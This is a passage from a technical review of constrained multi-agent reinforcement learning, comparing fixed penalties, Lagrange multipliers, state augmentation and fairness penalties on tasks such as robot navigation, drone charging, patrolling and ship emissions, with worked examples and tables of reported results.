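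Zhang, So and colleagues trained every method with three random seeds and tested it from 32 starting positions. The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run. According to their plots, agents with $\beta=0.02$ or a multiplier of 1 generally had low costs but frequent violations. With $\beta=0.5$ or a multiplier of 5, they were safe but had high costs. No baseline did considerably better than the others on all tasks. Def-MARL had low costs and a safety rate near 100% on every task.

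The paper's tables support the last part of this claim but give no figures for the baselines, so Def-MARL's advantage over the penalties is visible only in the plots. On the six tasks with three robots, Def-MARL's safety rate was between 97.9% and 99.0%. If each trained team faced all 32 starting positions, 3 to 6 of 288 agents became unsafe on each task.

### Why the largest penalty made agents give up

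In the corridor task, Def-MARL's robots reached all three goals. The penalty baseline left one robot behind with $\beta=0.02$, and its robots ignored the goals altogether with $\beta=0.5$. Zhang, So and colleagues attribute these failures to the penalty changing which policy is optimal, although in a figure caption they call this only part of the reason.

This explanation conflicts with Massiani and colleagues' result that a penalty above the threshold doesn't harm the best safe policy. If the robots can reach all the goals without a collision, raising $\beta$ cannot make it better to ignore the goals.

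A more likely cause is the randomness of the policies during training. The corridor is too narrow for two robots side by side, so random movements easily lead to collisions, and the penalty for each collision is 25 times as large at $\beta=0.5$ as at $\beta=0.02$. Robots that have not yet learned to cross in single file can then get more reward by avoiding the corridor, so they never get the practice they need. If so, the result is evidence that a large penalty hinders learning, and a penalty that grows during training might have worked better, as in the factory.

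Def-MARL has its own settings that trade safety against cost, including a safety margin for the agents' predictions. In the line task, raising the margin from 0 to its maximum of 0.5 increased the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% and the cost by about 25%. Zhang, So and colleagues used a margin of 0.4 on every task. But they set the largest budget used in training separately for each type of task, and for the running robots they had to estimate it by first training agents without the constraint. In a test on one task, budgets between half and one and a half times their estimate worked about equally well. Doubling the estimate raised the cost by 41%, and using a quarter of it lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%.

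### The Safety Gym counter-evidence

Massiani and colleagues cite Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as evidence that penalties work well in practice. They say that penalty methods found policies that met the constraints on Safety Gym and outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO. The 2019 paper introduced Safety Gym and its 18 single-agent test environments.

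The penalties that beat CPO there were Lagrange multipliers, adjusted during training and added to the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO. CPO also uses a penalty coefficient, but calculates it from scratch at every update. The result therefore favours one way of adjusting a penalty over another, and Ray and colleagues argue against fixed penalties. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found the same order, with multiplier methods safest and CPO-based methods next. On robot arms, however, agents with a multiplier struggled to earn rewards.

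Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing comparison with constant penalties. On each of eight single-agent tasks from Safety Gymnasium, they tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the last. They then compared the best weight for each cost limit with two automatic rules: the basic multiplier update and Stooke and colleagues' version, with its response to the rate of change switched off. The table gives the average return, followed by the average cost in brackets, over ten runs on the four navigation tasks:

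| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Basic multiplier | Stooke and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Button, 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Push, 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
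| Button, 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |

The fixed weight met the limit in four of the eight rows, the basic multiplier in five and the other rule in four. Several of the misses were tiny. Among the methods that met the limit, the fixed weight had the highest return only once, but its return was seldom much lower than the best. A fixed weight can therefore be a respectable baseline if it is chosen by a thorough sweep, at least with a single agent.

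### Sweeps and equal tuning

That sweep took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 training runs. It also gave the fixed penalty an advantage, because Spoor and colleagues chose its weight separately for each task and limit but used one group of settings for each automatic rule. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of attempts, or reports how much tuning each one received.

In the multi-agent studies, the penalty generally had the disadvantage:

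| | Penalty sizes | Agents learning together |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | One per game | 2 to 3 |
| Adalat and colleagues | One in three environments, none in the other three | 2 to 3 |
| Zhang, So and colleagues | Three, the same on every task | 2 to 16 |

Adalat and colleagues adjusted several settings of their own method for each environment. In the food-gathering task, for example, they turned off the bonus for trying less-used contracts because some safe contracts led to low rewards. They did not adjust the multipliers for each environment.

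Zhang, So and colleagues made a more even-handed comparison. All methods shared the same kind of network and most training settings, and each baseline kept its own settings across all tasks. They found that no single penalty works everywhere, which matters to someone who wants one setting for many tasks. A designer with a single task would choose the best weight for it, so the more relevant finding for them is that Def-MARL did better than all three weights on every task. But each weight was five times the last, and an untested value such as 0.2 might have come closer to Def-MARL's performance.

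### Violations during training

Most of these comparisons measure how agents behave at the end of training. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training. They argue that a fixed penalty does nothing to ensure safety during training, even if it leads to a safe final policy. Safety during training matters if the agents learn on real machines rather than in a simulator, where collisions harm no one.

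Which method looks best can depend on whether safety is measured during training or only at the end. Phasing in the factory penalties worked well by the end of training, but the agents had no penalty for collisions in the first 40% of episodes. Contract-based shields apply from the first step, so the agents never break the rule while learning. An agent that learns from a penalty by trial and error normally has to enter unsafe states before it learns to avoid them.

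### Larger teams

Results from small teams may not hold for larger ones. In the factory, the penalties slowed down eight agents but not four. Adalat and colleagues' comparison cannot show such an effect because it used at most three learning agents. Zhang, So and colleagues repeated their comparison with 5 and 7 agents on two tasks and with 8, 12 and 16 on another, where memory limits ruled out larger teams. Def-MARL outperformed the fixed penalties in all of these tests.

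They also trained Def-MARL with 8 agents and then tested it with up to 512 at the same density, but did not test the penalty baselines this way. The safety rate is measured per agent, so a small drop from 99.8% with 32 agents to 99.5% with 512 means that the average number of unsafe agents in a run rose from about 0.06 to 2.6. When the agents shared their budgets and all used the largest, the safety rate with 512 agents was 99.9%, or about one unsafe agent in every two runs. If no agent may ever enter an unsafe state, the share of runs without any violation would be a more suitable measure.

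## Why a constant penalty cannot set a visiting frequency

The tests described so far used penalties to keep agents out of certain states altogether. A frequency requirement instead sets how often an agent should be in a state. For example, a robot might have to spend 30% of its time in high-efficiency mode. Zhang and colleagues did not test a penalty for such requirements because they knew of no standard version. The mathematical reason is that, with a fixed reward, the best policy generally visits a state either as much as possible or as little as possible.

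### Two modes and a target of 30%

Suppose a robot chooses at every step between mode A, which earns a reward of 1, and mode B, which earns nothing. Mode A wears out the motor, so the designer wants the robot to use it only 30% of the time and subtracts $P$ from the reward in that mode. If the robot spends a share $x$ of its discounted time in mode A, its return at a discount factor of 0.99 is

$$100\,x\,(1-P)$$

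At $P=0.99$ the return is $x$, so the robot does best by always using mode A. At $P=1.01$ the return is $-x$, so the robot should never use mode A. At exactly $P=1$ the return is zero for every $x$, so a 30% share is no better or worse than any other. A learner would then settle on whichever mode it happened to estimate as better.

The formula does not include the target share. A designer would arrive at the same penalty of 1 whether the target was 10% or 80%, so the robot cannot learn the target from the penalty.

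### Why the best policy sits at a corner

Larger problems behave the same way because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. If several corners tie for the maximum, every point between them ties too. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. With three states and two actions there are only eight such policies, so apart from ties, varying the penalty can produce at most eight different visiting frequencies.

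As $P$ grows, each deterministic policy's return falls linearly, at a rate equal to its density of penalized states. The best policy at any $P$ is the one with the highest line. Raising $P$ can therefore only lower the best policy's density, and it does so in jumps, where two lines cross. The lines for the delivery robot's two routes cross at $P=4.66$, where its density drops from 1.95 to 0, so no penalty makes a density of 1 the only best choice.

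The argument also applies to a team with one shared reward, because a central planner could choose the team's joint actions just as a single agent chooses its own.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, such as its distance to a target, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as the goal. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic best policy, but a deterministic policy cannot always achieve the goal. In the two-mode example, a deterministic policy spends either all or none of its time in mode A.

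Giving each requirement its own weight does not solve the problem. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either return or stay. It should spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. A step at the base earns 1, and a step at a site earns that site's weight:

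- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every second step, which leaves too little time for at least one site.
- If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays at that site forever.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy has the same return.

Yet an agent can solve the task simply by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

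### An allowed risk of 1%

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty can enforce a limit of zero, and they use a small example to show why this does not extend to higher limits. An agent can stay in a safe state for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so a certain failure counts as a discounted risk of 0.1. The designer allows a risk of 0.01. The best policy within this limit takes the fatal action with probability 0.1. (This assumes that the agent chooses only once. If an agent that stays can choose again, as in the paper's diagram, the probability is about 0.09.)

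A penalty of 10 one step later has a present value of 1, which cancels the reward. If the penalty is below 10, the agent should always take the fatal action, and if it is above 10, the agent never should. At 10, every probability of taking the action has the same value, so a learner could end up failing every time. The best policies are also the same whether the designer allows a risk of 0.01 or 0.05.

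This does not contradict Paternain and colleagues' result that a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists. The right policy is optimal at that multiplier, but so are policies that break the limit, as in Alatur and colleagues' second example.

Unlike a limit of zero, a nonzero limit on visits to unsafe states generally requires a policy that sometimes takes the riskier action and sometimes the safer one. A reward-maximizing agent will mix two actions only if they have the same value, and then every mix earns the same reward, whether or not it meets the limit. Massiani and colleagues therefore consider penalties alone "ill-suited" to tasks that allow some risk.

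### When a constant penalty can reach the target

The jumps can be very small if conditions vary. Suppose mode A earns between 0 and 2 depending on the current workload, with every value equally likely at each step, and the robot sees the workload before choosing. It then uses mode A whenever the reward exceeds $P$, so with a penalty of 1.4 it uses mode A exactly 30% of the time. The policy is still deterministic, but the workload varies its choices. In a large and varied environment, a sweep over penalty sizes could therefore come close to a target frequency, but the designer would have to repeat the sweep whenever the typical workload changed.

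An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness as in soft actor-critic, also removes the jump, because each action's probability is then proportional to $e^{Q/T}$ at temperature $T$. The choice of mode has no effect on later options, so the two $Q$ values differ by $1-P$, and the robot uses mode A 30% of the time if

$$\frac{e^{(1-P)/T}}{e^{(1-P)/T}+1}=0.3\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P=1+T\ln\tfrac{7}{3}\approx 1+0.85\,T$$

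At $T=1$, the right penalty is 1.85, and setting it 0.1 too low raises the share only to 32%. At $T=0.1$, where the right penalty is 1.085, the same error raises the share to 54%. A high temperature makes the penalty easier to set, but it also makes the robot choose worse options more often in other decisions. At $T=1$, a robot with two options still picks the worse one 12% of the time when its value is 2 lower. With a constant penalty, the share also changes with the temperature, so lowering the temperature towards the end of training moves the share away from the target.

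In a game, such a bonus keeps agents from playing exact best replies. Gemp and colleagues bound the resulting loss for a bonus on the entropy of an agent's visits. If the agents play an equilibrium of the game with a bonus of weight $\tau$, then in the game without the bonus, agent $i$ can gain at most $\tau\log(|S||A_i|)$ by changing its policy, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ is the number of the agent's actions. With two states, two actions and a weight of 0.1, the bound is 0.14 per step.

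Agents with separate rewards can also reach a target frequency through a mixed equilibrium. In game A's mixed equilibrium, both agents go fast with probability $1/P^2$, which is 10% at a penalty of about 3.16. But utilitarian selection would not choose this equilibrium, because its total reward is 4.74, less than the 5.52 from a device that never recommends "both fast". Independent learners also tend to drift away from it.

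Utilitarian selection can set a different frequency in the same game. The device recommends "both slow" with probability $(P-1)/(P+1)$, which rises smoothly with $P$ and reaches 30% at $P=1.86$. The corner argument for a single agent does not apply, because the equilibrium conditions rule out always recommending "both slow" and the best remaining policy is random. But the penalty applies to "both fast", which never occurs, and its effect on the other outcomes depends on this game's rewards.

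### Changing the reward from round to round

A designer who knows the transition probabilities of a small problem can impose the target visiting frequency directly with a linear program. For the robot with two modes, requiring mode A to have a density of 30 yields a table of visits, which can be converted into a policy that picks mode A with probability 0.3. Zhang and colleagues' density-based method also uses a linear program, but it must satisfy the equilibrium conditions as well. Its average density errors for frequency were between 3.6 and 8.7 in the main results and higher over 20 more runs.

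For larger problems, Zahavy and colleagues show how to minimize a convex function of the visits with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They describe the method as a game between a policy player, which maximizes the current reward, and a cost player, which sets the next reward based on the visits so far. As a simple rule, the cost player can set the reward to the negative gradient of the function at the average of all earlier visits.

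Take half the squared distance between the share $x$ in mode A and the target of 0.3, and leave out mode A's own reward for now. The slope is $x-0.3$, so the reward for mode A in each round is 0.3 minus the average share so far:

| Round | Reward for mode A | Best policy | Average share in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (arbitrary start) | Always A | 100% |
| 2 | −0.70 | Always B | 50% |
| 3 | −0.20 | Always B | 33% |
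| 4 | −0.03 | Always B | 25% |
| 5 | 0.05 | Always A | 40% |
| 6 | −0.10 | Always B | 33% |
| 7 | −0.03 | Always B | 29% |
| 8 | 0.01 | Always A | 38% |
| 9 | −0.08 | Always B | 33% |
| 10 | −0.03 | Always B | 30% |

Every policy in the table is at a corner, but their average lies between the corners. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this average converges to a solution. With suitable players, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

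The method can also account for the reward of 1 for mode A. Suppose the designer subtracts $k|x-0.3|$ from the average reward per step, which is $x$. Increasing $x$ then changes the result by $1+k$ per unit below 30% and by $1-k$ per unit above it, so any $k$ above 1 makes exactly 30% the best share. As with a safety penalty, any size above a threshold works. If the designer instead subtracts a squared distance, $\tfrac{k}{2}(x-0.3)^2$, the best share is $0.3+1/k$, which is 40% at $k=10$ and approaches 30% as $k$ grows but never reaches it.

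The cost player needs the agent's visiting frequency for each state, which in practice it has to estimate from samples. Even excluding this estimation, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many samples when each round's policy is trained almost to its optimum. Zahavy and colleagues reduce this to about 100 times as many by updating the policy only once per round.

The designer must also turn the average into behaviour. Picking one of the ten policies at random and keeping it gives 30% in mode A in expectation, but the robot then uses a single mode for the whole run. If the designer instead averages the visits and converts them into one policy, the robot chooses mode A with probability 0.3 at each step. This is easy when the policy is stored as a table, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their policies,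 and that storing every network from training is impractical.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the agent alternate between policies while it is in use. They treat the Lagrange multipliers as part of the state, so the policy receives them as an input. The method has two phases:

1. **Training:** the agent practises with many different multipliers and learns the best policy for each. The multipliers do not adapt to its behaviour in this phase.
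2. **Use:** the multipliers start at zero. After each period of $T_0$ steps, every multiplier rises if the agent has missed the corresponding requirement and falls if it has done better than required.

For the robot with two modes, the multiplier replaces $P$. The robot uses mode A while the multiplier is below 1 and mode B while it is above 1. With a step size of 0.5 and a limit of 30%, a period in mode A raises the multiplier by $0.5\times0.7=0.35$, and a period in mode B lowers it by $0.5\times0.3=0.15$. The robot begins with three periods in mode A, which bring the multiplier to 1.05. One period in B lowers it to 0.90, another in A raises it to 1.25, and two in B lower it to 0.95. In the long run the rises and falls must balance, so the robot spends 3 periods out of 10 in mode A.

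As long as the multiplier does not hit zero, it is a running total of the agent's deviations from the requirement. This gives the agent a memory, which a policy that depends only on the current mode lacks.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that, with probability 1, the long-run averages meet the requirements. The average reward per step is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible gap between a requirement's reward and its threshold. For the robot, $B$ is 0.7, so the shortfall is at most about 0.12 with a step size of 0.5 and 0.0025 with a step size of 0.01. But with the smaller step size, the robot would spend its first 143 periods in mode A.

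The theorem assumes that the agent has learned the best policy for every multiplier and that some policy meets all requirements with some margin. A requirement of exactly 30% leaves no margin because it is both a minimum and a maximum, but a band from 29% to 31% leaves some. The robot with two modes needs only the maximum, because the reward for mode A pushes the robot up to it.

The guarantee also applies to long-run averages, but Zhang and colleagues measure discounted density. At their discount factor of 0.99, the first 1,000 steps receive more than 99.99% of the weight. A robot that switched modes only every 1,000 steps could therefore meet a 30% target in the long run and still have a density of almost 100 in its starting mode.

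Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on the base and the two sites, with periods of 10 steps. The policy switched as soon as the multiplier crossed 1, and the time at each site averaged exactly a third. They also tested an ordinary multiplier method, which adjusted its policy in small steps and had to relearn it after each crossing. Relearning took about 8,000 periods in the cycle they plotted. This method also met the requirements on average, but it neglected one site for much longer at a time.

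In a larger test, a single agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four minimums in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps, but the method did not set exact frequencies. On average, the agent spent well over the required time in every region because there was no other reward to limit that time.

A policy that can be adjusted after training still cannot set a visiting frequency if the multiplier then stays fixed. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) train separate value functions for the reward and the constraint and combine them with a multiplier only when the agents act. This lets a designer try many multipliers without retraining, which they did with teams of up to ten agents. In their example, one action has a reward value of 10 and a constraint value of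 −5, and another has values of 9 and −1. An agent should always take the first action when the multiplier is below 0.25 and always the second when it is above. The choice switches abruptly at 0.25, however many multipliers the designer tries. They also describe a version that uses the multiplier as an input to a single value function, but leave testing it to future work.

### Two agents and four regions

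*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two simulated agents in a 10-by-10-metre square. Each of four regions had to contain at least one agent at least 30% of the time. These shares add up to 120%, so one agent could not meet them alone. The agents gain nothing by being in the same region, because a region with both agents in it counts as covered only once.

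No fixed set of positive weights would make the two agents cover all four regions. They would collect the most reward by staying in the two regions with the highest weights. Even if all four weights were equal, staying would yield more reward than alternating, because travel takes time.

Agorio and colleagues trained the agents together for 150,000 episodes, drawing a shared set of multipliers at random for each episode. After training, each agent saw only its own position and kept its own copy of the multipliers, which it updated every 1,000 steps. The update required knowing which regions the other agent had covered, so the agents exchanged records of which regions had been occupied at which steps whenever they were within 2.5 metres of each other. An agent could therefore underestimate the team's coverage but never overestimate it.

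Over 200,000 steps, the agents met the requirement for all four regions, although they were in range of each other only 30% of the time. They had also learned to divide the work by going to different regions when two had equally high multipliers. In one encounter, an agent learned that the other was taking over the middle region, so it continued to the region on the far side.

The paper's theorem does not guarantee this result. It requires the shares to add up to no more than the number of agents minus one, which is 100% for two agents, and it assumes that the agents can always exchange messages. In another simulation, two agents met requirements of 50%, 40% and 30%, also 120% in total, for three zones of an office floor plan. Agorio and colleagues did not train a team with fixed weights for comparison, so the case against constant weights is theoretical. The agents share one team reward.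 With separate rewards, as in Zhang and colleagues' games, one agent might gain by leaving the patrol to the other, and the method does not prevent this.

Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025) allow for unreliable communication in a follow-up, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated five robots and six zones, with minimum shares of time from 10% to 60% that total 210%. The robots met all six minimums in each of five runs of 40,000 steps. One robot divided its time between the two least demanding zones.

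To keep the robots' copies of the multipliers from drifting apart, every update also shrinks each multiplier by a fraction $\alpha$. Past shortfalls therefore count for less, and the theorem guarantees each share only to within a margin of $\sqrt{\alpha M}$ for $M$ zones. In the experiment, $\alpha=0.01$ and $M=6$, so the margin is 24 percentage points, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any visits to the zones that require 10% or 20%. The robots did much better than the guarantee, but only if they could communicate well enough. In the main test, they could exchange messages when they were in line of sight or within 5 metres. When Agorio and colleagues reduced this distance to well below 4 metres, the robots no longer met every requirement.

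## Why fairness needs a penalty that depends on the imbalance

In Zhang and colleagues' example of a fairness requirement, a team of drones should use two charging stations equally often. A constant penalty fails here for the same reason it cannot set a visiting frequency: the drones would generally do best to use only one station. Fairness is harder still because the penalty should apply to whichever station the drones have overused so far, and that can change.

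### Moving the queue to the other station

Suppose each step is one charge, which earns 5 at the near station and 4 at the far one. The designer subtracts $P$ at the near station. If the drones use that station for a share $x$ of their charges, the average reward per charge is

$$x(5-P)+4(1-x)=4+x(1-P)$$

The drones should always use the near station when $P$ is below 1 and the far one when $P$ is above 1, which just moves the queue to the far station. When $P$ is exactly 1, every split gives the same reward.

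Adding a bonus at the far station doesn't help. If the designer subtracts $k$ at the near station and adds $k$ at the far one, the return changes by $-k(\rho_{\text{near}}-\rho_{\text{far}})$, which is highest when the drones use only the far station. The designer wants to subtract $k\,|\rho_{\text{near}}-\rho_{\text{far}}|$, whose slope changes sign where $\rho_{\text{near}}=\rho_{\text{far}}$, so the penalty has to switch from one station to the other at that point.

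A constant penalty can balance the stations if waiting already makes the busier one less attractive. Suppose queues lower each station's reward by twice its share of the charges, and each drone picks the better station for itself. Without a penalty, the near station gets 75% of charges, and a penalty of 1 there lowers this to 50%. But if a headwind then lowers the far station's basic reward from 4 to 3, the near station's share returns to 75% and the designer has to find a new penalty.

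### A penalty on the running difference

Let $D_t$ be the near station's lead, meaning the number of charges there minus the number at the far station after $t$ charges. The designer subtracts $k|D|$ after every charge. A charge at the near station earns 5 and raises $D$ by 1, while one at the far station earns 4 and lowers $D$ by 1, so the reward is always 4.5 plus half the change in $D$. Starting from $D_0=0$, the return is therefore

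$$\frac{4.5}{1-\gamma}+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,D_{t+1}-k\,|D_{t+1}|\right)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, each unit of lead is worth 0.005 per step. If $k$ is smaller than 0.005, the drones should always use the near station. If it is larger, they should alternate between the stations to keep the gap as small as possible.

The designer must also decide when to measure the gap. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. If one country gets all its deliveries in the first two months and the other gets all its deliveries in the last two, their totals match at the end but are 40,000 apart halfway through. If each gets 10,000 a month, their totals match every month. A penalty on the final gap treats the two plans alike, while a penalty applied every month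 favours the equal monthly deliveries.

### The cost of remembering

$D$ can't be determined from the drones' positions and battery levels. If the state omits it, the same charge in the same state earns different rewards at different times, and the learner has no information that explains the difference. Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of fairness non-Markovian because it depends on the history as well as the current state. Standard learning methods work again if the state includes a memory, such as a count of past visits.

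Drones without a memory could toss a coin before each charge to decide which one charges. This meets the density version of fairness, which compares expected visits, but the gap between the actual counts tends to grow. It averages about 8 after 100 charges and about 80 after 10,000.

A memory of everything can become very large. Suppose ten agents each receive up to 1 unit of some resource per step, and the learner stores their totals in whole units. After 100 steps there are about 100 possible values per agent, or $10^{20}$ combinations. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

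$$Z_i^t=\gamma_p Z_i^{t-1}+u_i^t$$

where $u_i^t$ is what agent $i$ receives at step $t$. If this is at most 1, the memory never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma_p)$, which is 10 at $\gamma_p=0.9$. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of agents, but no longer with time.

They tested this with an allocator that gave two resources per step to ten agents, two of whom always valued the resources highly. Most of the allocator's reward came from improvements in a fairness score. With full totals, it learned fair policies for episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an allocator without memory. With a fading memory, it learned fair policies in the longest episodes too. The best $\gamma_p$ was 0.9 for one fairness score and 0.99 for another.

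Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to the growing totals. But fairness depends on how the totals compare, so an allocator given only differences from the average might have performed much better. None of their three configurations limits the input this way. The drones, for example, need only $D$, which stays at 0 or 1 under the best policy no matter how long they operate.

Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Suppose the far station closes for repairs while the drones charge 100 times at the near one. With a full memory, the drones then make their next 100 charges at the far station, which creates the queue that the requirement was meant to prevent. With $\gamma_p=0.9$, the near station's remembered lead levels off at 10 and disappears after about 7 charges at the far station, so the drones never make up the other 93.

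### Information about the other agents

No drone can calculate the team's gap from its own visits alone. Agorio and colleagues' patrolling agents, which used state augmentation, had to exchange records for a similar reason. If each drone balanced its own visits, the team's visits would also be balanced, but drones might have to make long detours. For example, when half the drones work next to each station, these detours would be unnecessary because the team is already balanced if every drone uses the station beside it.

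In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) penalized a difference in recent rewards instead of visits. Two learners repeatedly chose between a high and a low reward, and both got nothing if they chose the same one. Whenever a learner had earned less than the other over the last two rounds, a fraction of the difference was subtracted from its reward. With a fraction of one half, pairs learned to take turns at the high reward much sooner. Without the penalty, pairs needed more than 100,000 rounds to take turns reliably in the simpler version of the game, compared with about 25 for human players. The penalty needs only a short memory, but each learner must know the other's rewards.

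### Equal visits and equal rewards

Equal use of two stations is not the same as equal treatment of the drones. If one drone always uses the near station and the other always uses the far one, the stations are balanced, but the first drone earns 5 per charge and the second earns 4. If both always use the near station and never have to wait, they earn the same, but the far station is never used. The fairness requirement in Zhang and colleagues' Hunters game even makes hunter 1 hunt twice as often as the average of the other two.

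In most recent work on multi-agent fairness, the penalty applies to a statistic of how rewards or costs are distributed across the whole group. Three methods from 2026 each use a different statistic.

**A gap between groups.** Fair-PPO, by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, is for agents that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as impaired mobility. It offers three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same average expected return. Conditional statistical parity requires this within each subgroup that shares a legitimate attribute, such as a patient's medical priority. Counterfactual fairness requires every agent's expected return to stay the same if all agents' sensitive attributes were reversed. For demographic parity, the penalty is

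$$\lambda\Big(\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1-\bar G_0\big|+\beta\,\big|\bar V_1(s)-\bar V_0(s)\big|\Big)$$

where $\bar G$ is a group's average return in the last episode and $\bar V$ is its average predicted return from the current state. A central procedure computes the penalty, while the agents train separately.

As written, this formula does not directly affect which actions the agents choose. The past returns are fixed numbers, so their gradient is zero, and the predictions come from the value function instead of the policy. The penalty can influence actions only if the policy and value function share network weights, or if the code also uses the penalty elsewhere, such as in the reward.

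**Inequality among all agents.** *EcoFair-CH-MARL* (Alqithami, 2026) trains a simulated fleet of 50 ships travelling between 16 ports under a shared emissions limit. Every ship's reward drops by $\beta_t\,\phi(c)$, where $c$ lists the ships' accumulated costs. The statistic $\phi$ is either the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all costs are equal, or 1 minus the ratio of the lowest cost to the highest. The weight $\beta_t$ increases during training, either steadily or whenever inequality exceeds a target, up to a maximum. Raising the weight over time is meant to keep the ships from settling early on a trivial kind of equality. Unlike a typical Lagrange multiplier, the weight never decreases.

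**Distance from the average.** Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, presented at AAMAS 2026, allow each agent's outcome $x_i$ to differ from the mean $\bar x$ by a tolerance $\tau$. Anything beyond that is the agent's excess:

$$e_i=\max\big(0,\;|x_i-\bar x|-\tau\bar x\big),\qquad H=\tfrac12\sum_i|e_i-\bar e|$$

A multiplier rises while the Minimum Reallocation of Excess ($H$) per agent exceeds a limit, and falls when it is below that limit. When agents act on individual signals, only agents outside the tolerance receive a penalty, in proportion to their excess. The method can be added to existing learning algorithms.

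These statistics can disagree completely. Suppose two slow and two fast agents share 20 units, with a tolerance of 10%:

| Allocation | Slow agents | Fast agents | Gap between groups | Gini | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 0 | 0.23 | 2.5 |

Allocation B is the least fair by the gap between groups, A by the Gini coefficient and C by $H$. Even the same definition of fairness can lead to different penalties. A preprint of the Fair-PPO paper (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the differences between individual slow and fast agents instead of comparing group averages, which would give allocation A a score of 20 instead of 0.

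$H$ has a flaw. It is zero for allocation A, even though two of the four agents get nothing, because all four are equally far from the mean and so have equal excesses. With only two agents, $H$ is always zero. In allocation A, moving 1 unit from an agent with 10 to an agent with 0 raises $H$ from 0 to 1, which contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' proposition that such a transfer cannot increase it. Counting only outcomes above the mean, as one of their later propositions does, would avoid the problem.

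### Fairer, or only worse for everyone

A penalty on inequality can reward agents for making the better-off worse off. Suppose two ships have costs of 1 and 3, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the lower-cost ship wastes fuel until its cost is also 3, the coefficient drops to 0. With a single penalty of $\beta$ times the coefficient for each ship, this saves the fleet $0.5\beta$ in penalties but adds 2 to its costs, so wasting fuel increases the fleet's total reward if $\beta$ is above 4.

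Something like this may have happened in one of Alqithami's tests. With QMIX, a learning algorithm that combines the agents' values into one team value, the fleet had a Gini coefficient of 0 and the worst return, −1,623. Alqithami suspects that the costs collapsed to a single value. The main version, which uses PPO, had a coefficient of 0.124 and a return of −989.

All three papers use two older fairness methods, FEN and SOTO, as comparisons. FEN switches between an efficient policy and fairer ones, and SOTO gives each agent a selfish and a team-oriented policy. On the shipping task, the Gini coefficient was 0.225 for SOTO and 0.292 for FEN, although FEN's return was much better, at −533. The main version's coefficient is 45% lower than SOTO's, but this difference of 0.10 is smaller than either method's standard deviation, and Alqithami generally used only three runs per method.

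La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom needed help to move around. The three learning agents assigned escorts, wards and doctors, and the penalty applied to the gap in rewards between patients with and without impaired mobility:

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
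| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| PPO without a penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
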